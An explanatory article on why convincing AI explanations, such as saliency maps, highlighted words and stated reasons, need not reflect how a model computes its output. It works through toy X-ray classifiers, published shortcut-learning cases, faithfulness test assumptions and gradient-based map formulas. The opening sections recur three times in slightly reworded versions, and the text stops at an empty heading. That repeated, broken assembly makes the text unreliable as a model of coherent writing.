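# Plausible but unfaithful: mistaking convincing AI explanations for accurate ones, from saliency maps to chain-of-thought

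## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

People who rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) model often want to know why it gave a particular output. Researchers have built many methods that explain outputs with a heat map over an image, a set of highlighted words or a paragraph of reasons. In the research literature, an explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, but researchers in several parts of the field have taken plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.

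Most of the models discussed here are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, then sums the results and passes them on. Training adjusts the parameters until the network produces the right outputs on a large set of examples. The numbers the network computes internally for a particular input are its activations. A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it.

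Anyone who has the model's files can inspect all of this arithmetic, but there is too much of it to understand. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a chest X-ray network with 6,963,081 parameters, which is small by current standards. A radiologist could not learn from a printout of them why one image got a high score. Researchers therefore turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model that nobody designed to be readable, usually after the model has produced its output. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reviewed more than 110 explanation methods for natural language processing (NLP) and sorted them into five families, four of them post-hoc.

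### An X-ray classifier

Imagine a classifier that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia using two features. One is an opacity, a pale patch in the lung that can be a sign of the disease. The other is a tag that one hospital leaves in the corner of its images. Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is

score = 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × opacity.

An image containing both the opacity and the tag scores 1.0. An explanation method returns a heat map with a bright spot over the opacity. A radiologist would find this reasonable, since that is where a radiologist would look. But deleting the opacity lowers the score only to 0.9, while deleting the tag lowers it to 0.1, so the heat map highlights a feature that contributed just a tenth of the score.

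The example simplifies a real problem. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The gap is so wide that anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the disease. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The team also trained a network to recognise the hospital. It was correct on more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 at a third system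 in Indiana.

The real case is also more complicated than the formula, because the cue that identified the hospital was spread across much of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over a token would not have removed the cue.

### The two definitions

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. Even simplifying an explanation makes it persuasive in this sense. If the closest match to a model is a decision tree (a flow chart of questions) forty levels deep, a researcher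 who cuts everything below the tenth level has traded accuracy for readability. Herman worried that because users trust explanations that fit their expectations, users whose expectations are wrong will give higher grades to explanations that fit their mistakes. Publication then makes the problem worse, because others copy the methods that score well.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), drawing on Herman, defined plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and later work has mostly kept their definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a neural network has to mean the computation that produced the output. Herman defined a persuasive explanation as one that is less faithful than it could be, so an explanation could not be both persuasive and as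 faithful as possible. Jacovi and Goldberg instead treat plausibility and faithfulness as separate scales, so an explanation can rate high or low on each independently. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the same distinction to language models' explanations of their own answers.

An explanation's plausibility depends on who is reading it, while its faithfulness depends on the model. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a graph of relevance scores across a network's layers, which may be clear to a developer but meaningless to a member of the public. To illustrate faithfulness, let A be the original classifier and B a second one that uses the same two features with the weights swapped.

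| Classifier | Both present | Opacity deleted | Tag deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × opacity | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: 0.1 × tag + 0.9 × opacity | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A and B return the same score for the image with both features. A radiologist would find the same heat map over the opacity equally plausible for both, though it is faithful only for B. Because the image, score and heat map are identical in the two cases, you can't tell by examining them whether the explanation is faithful.

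All four combinations of plausibility and faithfulness occur. The opacity map is plausible, but faithful only for B. A map that highlights the tag is faithful for A, but most doctors would find it absurd. A map that highlights empty background is neither plausible nor faithful for either classifier.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a faithful explanation that looked wrong. The study compared two image classifiers with similarly strong test accuracy. The heat map for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider. The heat map for the other classifier, an older type of model, concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag that nobody had noticed. When the team cut the tag out, the older classifier's decision for "horse" weakened markedly,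 while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The strange heat map was right, and a reader who dismissed it as noise would have missed the classifier's reliance on the tag. More generally, Lyu and colleagues point out that an implausible explanation may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the model works in a way no human would.

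The neural network in that study had also come to depend on an artefact, using the artificial padding at the edges of the images to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected its heat maps by hand.

An explanation can also have one of these properties in full and lack the other. Lyu and colleagues observe that a copy of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but convince no one, and that a copy of the reasons people give for their own decisions would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a newer way for an explanation to be faithful but not plausible. Some recent methods train one network to turn activations into text and another to recover the activations from that text. The two networks could succeed by using a private code that is completely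 accurate but meaningless to people.

Plausibility and faithfulness both leave open whether the model works as the world does. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes this point about faithfulness, which concerns the match between explanation and model. Opacities are signs of pneumonia, so "because of the opacity" is a fair statement about the disease even though it is false of classifier A. "Because of the tag" is true of A, but that doesn't mean tags cause pneumonia. I suspect plausible explanations are convincing in large part because readers check them against medicine, find them correct, and assume they are also correct about the model.

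## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

People who rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) model often want to know why it gave a particular output. Researchers have built many methods that explain outputs with a heat map over an image, a set of highlighted words or a paragraph of reasons. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces the reader and faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, but people in several parts of the field have taken plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.

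Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, then sums the results and passes them on. Training adjusts the parameters until the network produces the right outputs on a large set of examples. The numbers the network computes inside its layers while processing a particular input are called activations. A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It writes text by repeating this step.

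Anyone who has the model's files can read all of this arithmetic, but there is too much of it to make sense of. The chest X-ray network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) has 6,963,081 parameters, which is small by current standards, and reading them all would not tell a radiologist why one image got a high score. Researchers therefore use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces, usually after the output, for a model that nobody designed to be readable. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 explanation methods for natural language processing (NLP) and sorts them into five families, four of them post-hoc.

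### An X-ray classifier

Imagine a classifier that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia using two features. One is an opacity, a pale patch in the lung that can be a sign of the disease. The other is a tag that one hospital leaves in the corner of its images. Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is

score = 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × opacity.

An image with both features, the opacity and the tag, scores 1.0. An explanation method produces a heat map with a bright spot over the opacity. A radiologist would find this reasonable, since they would look there too. But deleting the opacity only lowers the score to 0.9, while deleting the tag lowers it to 0.1. The heat map highlights a feature that contributed only a tenth of the score.

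The example simplifies a real problem. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Anything that identifies the hospital therefore predicts the disease. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each hospital's images separately and 0.815 at a third system in Indiana.

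The real case is also more complicated than the formula, because painting over the token would not have removed the cue. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

### The two definitions

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. Even simplifying an explanation can make it persuasive in this sense. If the closest match to a model is a decision tree (a flow chart of questions) forty levels deep, a researcher who cuts everything below the tenth level has traded accuracy for readability. Herman worried that when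 people grade explanations, they trust the ones that fit their expectations, so the grading can reward explanations that match users' mistakes. Publication then makes the problem worse, because others copy the methods that score well.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew on Herman and gave the definitions that later work has mostly kept. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a neural network has to mean the computation that produced the output. Herman defined a persuasive explanation as less faithful than it could be, so no explanation could be both persuasive and as faithful as possible. Jacovi and Goldberg instead treated plausibility and faithfulness as separate scales, so an explanation can be high or low on either one regardless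 of the other. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) applied both terms to the explanations that language models write of their own answers.

Plausibility depends on the reader. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a graph of relevance scores across a network's layers, which may be perfectly clear to a developer but meaningless to a member of the public. Faithfulness depends on the model, which we can illustrate by comparing the original classifier, A, with a second one, B, that uses the same two features with the weights swapped.

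| Classifier | Both present | Opacity deleted | Tag deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × opacity | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: 0.1 × tag + 0.9 × opacity | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A and B return the same score for the image with both features, and a radiologist would find a heat map over the opacity equally plausible for either one. The heat map is faithful for B but unfaithful for A. The radiologist can't discover this by examining the image, the score and the heat map, because all three are the same in both cases.

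All four combinations of the two properties occur. The opacity map is plausible, but it is faithful only for B. A map that highlights the tag is faithful for A, but most doctors would find it implausible. A map that highlights empty background is implausible, and it is unfaithful for both classifiers.

A faithful explanation can look wrong. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers, both with excellent test accuracy. The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider. The heat map for the other classifier, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that nobody had noticed. When the team cut out the tag, the older classifier's decision for "horse" weakened markedly, while the neural network's barely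 changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The strange heat map had correctly shown that the older classifier relied on the tag, and a reader who dismissed the map as noise would have missed this. Lyu and colleagues note more generally that an implausible explanation may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the model works in a way no human would.

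The neural network in that study also had a fault. Its output for aeroplanes depended partly on the artificial padding at the edges of the images, and the researchers had missed this when they inspected its heat maps by hand.

An explanation can be completely faithful without being at all plausible, or the reverse. Lyu and colleagues observe that a copy of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but convince no one, while a copy of the reasons people give for their own decisions would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how an explanation could be accurate but unreadable in some recent methods, which train one network to turn activations into text and another to recover the activations from that text. The two networks could succeed by settling on a private code that is gibberish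 to any human.

Neither "plausible" nor "faithful" describes how the model relates to the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that even a perfectly faithful explanation does not show whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Opacities are signs of pneumonia, so "because of the opacity" is a fair statement about the disease, but it is misleading about classifier A. "Because of the tag" is true of A, which doesn't mean that tags cause pneumonia. Checking an explanation against medical knowledge therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful to the model.

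### An inference with a missing premise

Written out, the mistake looks like this:

1. The explanation method outputs X as the reason for the model's output.
2. A sensible person making the same judgement would rely on X.
3. Therefore the model relied on X.

For classifier A, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, at least if "relied on X" means that X contributed more than a tenth of the score. Premise 2 is about people, and nothing connects premise 1 to the model. The argument also needs the premise that if the model had not relied on X, the method would probably have output something else.

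Probability makes the gap easier to see. How far a heat map should move anyone's opinion depends on the ratio

P(method outputs X | model relied on X) ÷ P(method outputs X | model did not rely on X),

which multiplies the odds that the person gave to the conclusion beforehand. Suppose the method highlights whatever pale patch it finds inside the ribcage, for any classifier at all. Both probabilities are then 1, the ratio is 1, and the heat map leaves the odds exactly where they were, however good it looks. Deleting the opacity and scoring the image again is a different matter, because the result is 0.9 if the classifier is A and 0.1 if it is B. That check could have come out against the explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran one of the same kind when they cut out the source tag.

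Premise 2 has some support, since opacities do predict pneumonia and a network that learned from good data may well depend on them. But this is a reason to believe the conclusion before anyone runs the method, and the heat map adds nothing to it. The reason is also weakest when people suspect that the model has found a shortcut, which is when they most want an explanation. Lyu and colleagues remark that if models could be trusted to work as people do, there would be no need to explain them.

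The scores researchers give explanation methods can also reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* finds that many existing measures check an explanation against prior human knowledge, such as which part of a picture contains the object.

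## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

People who rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) model often want to know why it gave a particular output. Researchers have built many methods that explain outputs with a heat map over an image, a set of highlighted words or a paragraph of reasons. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, but people in several parts of the field have taken plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.

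Most of the models discussed here are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, sums the results and passes them on. Training adjusts the parameters until the network produces the right outputs on a large set of examples. The numbers the network computes while processing a particular input are its activations. A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It writes text by repeating this step.

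Anyone who has the model's files can read all of this arithmetic, but there is too much of it to follow. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied a chest X-ray network with 6,963,081 parameters. That is small by current standards, yet a printout of them all would not tell a radiologist why one image got a high score. Researchers therefore use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model that wasn't designed to be readable, usually after the model has produced its output. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods for natural language processing (NLP) and sorted them into five families, four of them post-hoc.

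### An X-ray classifier

Imagine a classifier that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia using two features. One is an opacity, a pale patch in the lung that can be a sign of the disease. The other is a tag that one hospital leaves in the corner of its images. Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is

score = 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × opacity.

An image containing both the opacity and the tag scores 1.0. An explanation method produces a heat map with a bright spot over the opacity. A radiologist would find this reasonable, since that is where a radiologist would look. But deleting the opacity lowers the score only to 0.9, while deleting the tag lowers it to 0.1, so the heat map emphasizes a feature that contributed only a tenth of the score.

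The example simplifies a real problem. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. In the pooled data, anything that reveals the hospital therefore helps predict the disease. Ranking the test images by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The team trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital and 0.815 at a third system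 in Indiana.

Painting over the token would not have removed the cue to the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

### The two definitions

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. Even simplifying an explanation can make it persuasive in this sense. If the closest match to a model is a decision tree (a flow chart of questions) forty levels deep, a researcher who cuts everything below the tenth level trades accuracy for readability. Herman worried that when people grade explanations, they can favor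 the ones that share their mistakes, because users trust explanations that fit their expectations. Publication makes this worse, because others copy the methods that score well.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew on Herman to define plausibility and faithfulness, and later work has mostly kept their definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a neural network has to mean the computation that produced the output. Herman defined a persuasive explanation as one that is less faithful than it could be, so no explanation could be both persuasive and as faithful as possible. Jacovi and Goldberg instead treat plausibility and faithfulness as separate scales, so an explanation can be high or low on either. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju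 (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied both terms to the explanations that language models write of their own answers.

Plausibility depends on the reader. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a graph of relevance scores across a network's layers, which may be clear to a developer but meaningless to a member of the public. Faithfulness, however, depends on the model. As an example, classifier B uses the same two features as the original classifier, A, but with the weights swapped.

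| Classifier | Both present | Opacity deleted | Tag deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × opacity | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: 0.1 × tag + 0.9 × opacity | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Given the image with both features, A and B return the same score. The same heat map over the opacity would seem equally plausible to a radiologist in either case, but it is faithful only for B. The radiologist cannot tell the two cases apart by examining the image, the score and the heat map.

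All four combinations of plausibility and faithfulness occur. The opacity map is plausible for both classifiers but faithful only for B. A map that highlights the tag is faithful for A, but most doctors would find it implausible. A map that highlights empty background is neither plausible nor faithful for either classifier.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a faithful explanation that looked wrong. The team examined two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy. The heat map for the first, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The heat map for the second, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that had gone unnoticed. When the team cut out the tag, the older classifier's decision for "horse"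 weakened markedly, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The strange heat map was right, and a reader who dismissed it as noise would have missed the classifier's reliance on the tag. Lyu and colleagues note that an implausible explanation may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model works in a way no human would.

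The neural network in that study also had a fault, because its output for aeroplanes depended partly on the artificial padding at the edges of the images. The researchers had missed this when they inspected its heat maps by hand.

An explanation can be completely faithful but not at all plausible, or the reverse. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a copy of all the model's parameters, which would be perfectly faithful but convince no one. A copy of the reasons that people give for their own decisions would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a newer way for an explanation to be accurate but unreadable. Some recent methods train one network to turn activations into text and another to recover the activations from that text. The two networks could succeed by settling on a private code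 that is entirely accurate but that no human could understand.

Neither "plausible" nor "faithful" describes how the model relates to the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't establish whether the model works as the phenomenon does. Opacities really are signs of pneumonia, so "because of the opacity" is a fair statement about the disease, but it is misleading about classifier A. "Because of the tag" is true of A, even though tags don't cause pneumonia. Checking an explanation against medical knowledge therefore doesn't show whether it is faithful to the classifier.

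### An inference with a missing premise

Written out, the mistake looks like this:

1. The explanation method outputs X as the reason for the model's output.
2. A sensible person making the same judgement would rely on X.
3. Therefore the model relied on X.

For classifier A, both premises are true but the conclusion is false, at least if "relied on X" means that X contributed more than a tenth of the score. Premise 2 is about people, and nothing connects premise 1 to the model. The argument also needs the premise that the method would probably have output something else if the model had not relied on X.

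Probability makes the gap easier to see. How far a heat map should move anyone's opinion depends on the ratio

P(method outputs X | model relied on X) ÷ P(method outputs X | model did not rely on X),

which multiplies the odds that the person gave to the conclusion beforehand. Suppose the method highlights whatever pale patch lies inside the ribcage, for any classifier at all. Both probabilities are then 1, the ratio is 1, and the heat map leaves the odds exactly where they were, however good it looks. Deleting the opacity and scoring the image again is a different matter, because the result is 0.9 if the classifier is A and 0.1 if it is B. That check could have come out against the explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran one of the same kind when they cut out the source tag.

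Premise 2 has some support. Opacities do predict pneumonia, so a network that learned from good data may well depend on them. But this is a reason to believe the conclusion before anyone runs the method, and the heat map adds nothing to it. This reason is also weakest when people suspect that the model has found a shortcut, which is when they most want explanations.

Scoring an explanation method by its agreement with what people already know also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Such knowledge is independent of the model, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out, so the score carries no information about how the model works. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized a wider habit of building intuition from striking examples, which they said had produced illusory progress in some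 cases. They called for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) frames this demand as a question about any method: if the supposed mechanism were absent, how likely would the method be to reveal its absence?

### What faithfulness tests assume

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need some idea of what would count as failure. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests and identified three assumptions behind them, which they described without endorsing.

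The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. An explanation that can itself make decisions, such as a decision tree, is also unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, pointing out that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by quite different steps. The X-ray classifiers show a practical problem too. In a collection where the tag appears on every image with an opacity and on no others, A and B always agree. An experimenter with only that collection would judge a method unfaithful for explaining them differently, although a faithful method should do so because they reason differently.

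The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes greatly between near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs would therefore be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues also doubt this assumption, because a network might correctly label two almost identical cat photographs using the body's shape in one and the ears' shape in the other.

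Heat maps need the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tests that delete the highest-scoring parts and expect the output to change rely on this assumption. The X-ray formula satisfies it by construction, so the deletions give clear results. If either the tag or the opacity were enough for a full score, deleting one at a time from an image with both would change nothing, and someone relying on the deletion test would conclude that neither matters.

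### Leaving people out of the test

Explanations can help people without being faithful, so testing whether they help does not avoid the need for these assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that puts a heat map over a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better at the task, because they trust the model only when the highlighting looks sensible. Yet every heat map is false, since the highlighted text was chosen at random and had no special part in the model's answer. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance in the same way.

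Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it; if they understood the model well enough for that, they would not need the explanation. Nor should the tests rely on correct answers supplied by people, because a faithful method has to account for a model's errors as well as its successes. Jacovi and Goldberg make no exception for models whose designers call them inherently interpretable, which they regard as another claim to test.

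The rule doesn't clearly cover some experiments in which people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. Participants don't give an opinion of the explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg list the procedure among the applications of the model assumption. But Lyu and colleagues caution that if participants fail, the explanation may have been unfaithful or merely hard to follow, so the results can still depend on plausibility.

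Plausibility still matters, because an explanation that nobody can follow is little use to a doctor or a judge. But pursuing it for its own sake is dangerous. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats this as an ethical issue, because the person asking wants to understand the decision rather than be persuaded.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers mostly used the three assumptions to show that a method was not faithful, by finding a case where it broke one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive because an explanation approximates a larger computation, so it loses information and must be wrong on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They asked instead for measures that would show when a method is faithful enough to use, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of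 the input.

The X-ray classifier shows why the region matters. For A, the heat map over the opacity is badly misleading on images that carry the tag. On an image with an opacity and no tag, the same heat map is correct, because the score is 0.1 and all of it comes from the opacity. Explanations also differ in completeness, meaning whether they mention every factor that mattered. For an image with both features, "The tag raised the score" is accurate but incomplete, because the opacity contributed too.

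Researchers have not yet agreed on the formal measure of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg called for. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe faithfulness as a shared requirement that remains incompletely specified, and show that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Faithfulness also matters legally in the United States, where creditors who turn down a loan application must state their principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring reasons that reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

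### Three methods, the same three stages

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) argues that explanation methods for images, text and graphs have all followed the same pattern. Researchers introduce a method with simple demonstrations but no guarantees that bear on real tasks. Someone then evaluates it from a new angle and finds serious limits. Further evaluations contradict one another, until nobody can say which version of the method to use for which task.

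Saliency maps, used to explain image models, score each part of a picture by its importance to the output. Their developers compared them largely by eye until 2018, when researchers scrambled a network's parameters and found that many of the maps hardly changed. For text models, many papers presented attention weights, which set how much of each token's information is passed on, as measures of importance. In 2019, critics found very different weights that gave nearly the same output, but other researchers disputed that year what this proved.

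The third case is the most informative because the developers used numerical tests from the start. Graph neural networks process data made of linked points, such as the atoms of a molecule, and an explanation picks out the part of the graph that drove the output. Researchers built artificial graphs in which a small planted pattern, such as a house shape, determined the right answer, then checked whether the explanation found it. Critics objected that a network might need only part of the pattern, or might give one answer by default and never use that answer's pattern. One study found that simple baselines almost always beat the specialised methods on the original artificial graphs, and that plain gradients (how much the output shifts when an input shifts slightly) did best on ten real datasets, but another study found a specialised method clearly ahead on different real datasets. The first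 study also offered a decision tree for choosing a method, but the method that performed best on a new dataset was one the tree never recommended.

Chaszczewicz chose these three histories to illustrate a pattern and did not survey the field, so they don't establish how common the pattern is. But they show that replacing visual impressions with numbers was not enough to settle which explanations to trust. Chaszczewicz advises treating an explanation as itself a black box if it comes without guarantees for the task at hand.

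## Saliency maps and the randomization tests

The best-known methods for making saliency maps all start from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. The methods use the gradient differently, and some of these differences mattered more than their developers expected.

### How the maps are computed

Let x be the image, as a list of pixel values, and let S(x) be the score that the network gives to one class, such as "pneumonia". The simplest method outputs the gradient itself, one number per pixel:

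gradient map = ∂S/∂x.

The computer finds these numbers by backpropagation, the same procedure used in training. It starts at the score and works back through the layers, multiplying at each step by the effect of one layer on the next. For classifier A, whose score is 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × opacity, the gradient is 0.9 for the tag and 0.1 for the opacity. These values are the same for every image, including images with no tag.

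Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value:

x ⊙ ∂S/∂x,

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. For classifier A and an image with an opacity but no tag, this gives 0 for the tag and 0.1 for the opacity, which is what each feature contributed.

Both methods go wrong when the score has levelled off. Suppose a classifier adds the two features but caps the result, so that S = min(1, tag + opacity). With both features present the sum is 2, a slight change to either one leaves the score at 1, and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by choosing a baseline image x̄, usually all black, and averaging the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the real image:

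(x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

In the capped example, the baseline has neither feature. Each gradient is 1 along the first half of the path, where the sum is still below 1, and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, so each feature gets 0.5 and the two add up to the score.

Guided Backpropagation changes how gradients pass backward through a ReLU, a function that most of these networks apply after each layer. A ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let f be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and R the gradient that reaches it on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes back R if f is positive and zero otherwise. Guided Backpropagation passes back R only if both f and R are positive, and zero otherwise. If f is 3 and R is −2, the ordinary method passes back −2 and the guided one passes back 0. This removes much of the clutter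 from the picture, but the result is no longer the gradient of the score.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and each filter produces a feature map of how strongly each location matched it. Grad-CAM gives the k-th feature map, Aᵏ, a weight equal to the average gradient over its Z positions, then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative totals:

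αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

If two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1, a location where their values are 3 and 1 gets a score of 5. A location where their values are 1 and 4 gets −2, which becomes 0. The resulting map is blurry because the last layer has few positions, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

### Judging maps by eye

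Raw gradient maps are noisy, and the object in them is faint. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) made the maps clearer by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging the copies' gradient maps. They chose noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range because it produced the best-looking maps, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* followed earlier papers in comparing methods by visual inspection, because "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation of sensitivity maps". One criterion was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. The other was whether the map for "monkey", in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, concentrates on the monkey. The paper reports that, across 200 random images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than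 those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

Visual coherence measures how plausible a saliency map is, not how faithful it is. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle in raw gradient maps might faithfully show what the network does. They also noticed that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps at its best but seemed the weakest at separating one object from another.

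### Scrambling the network

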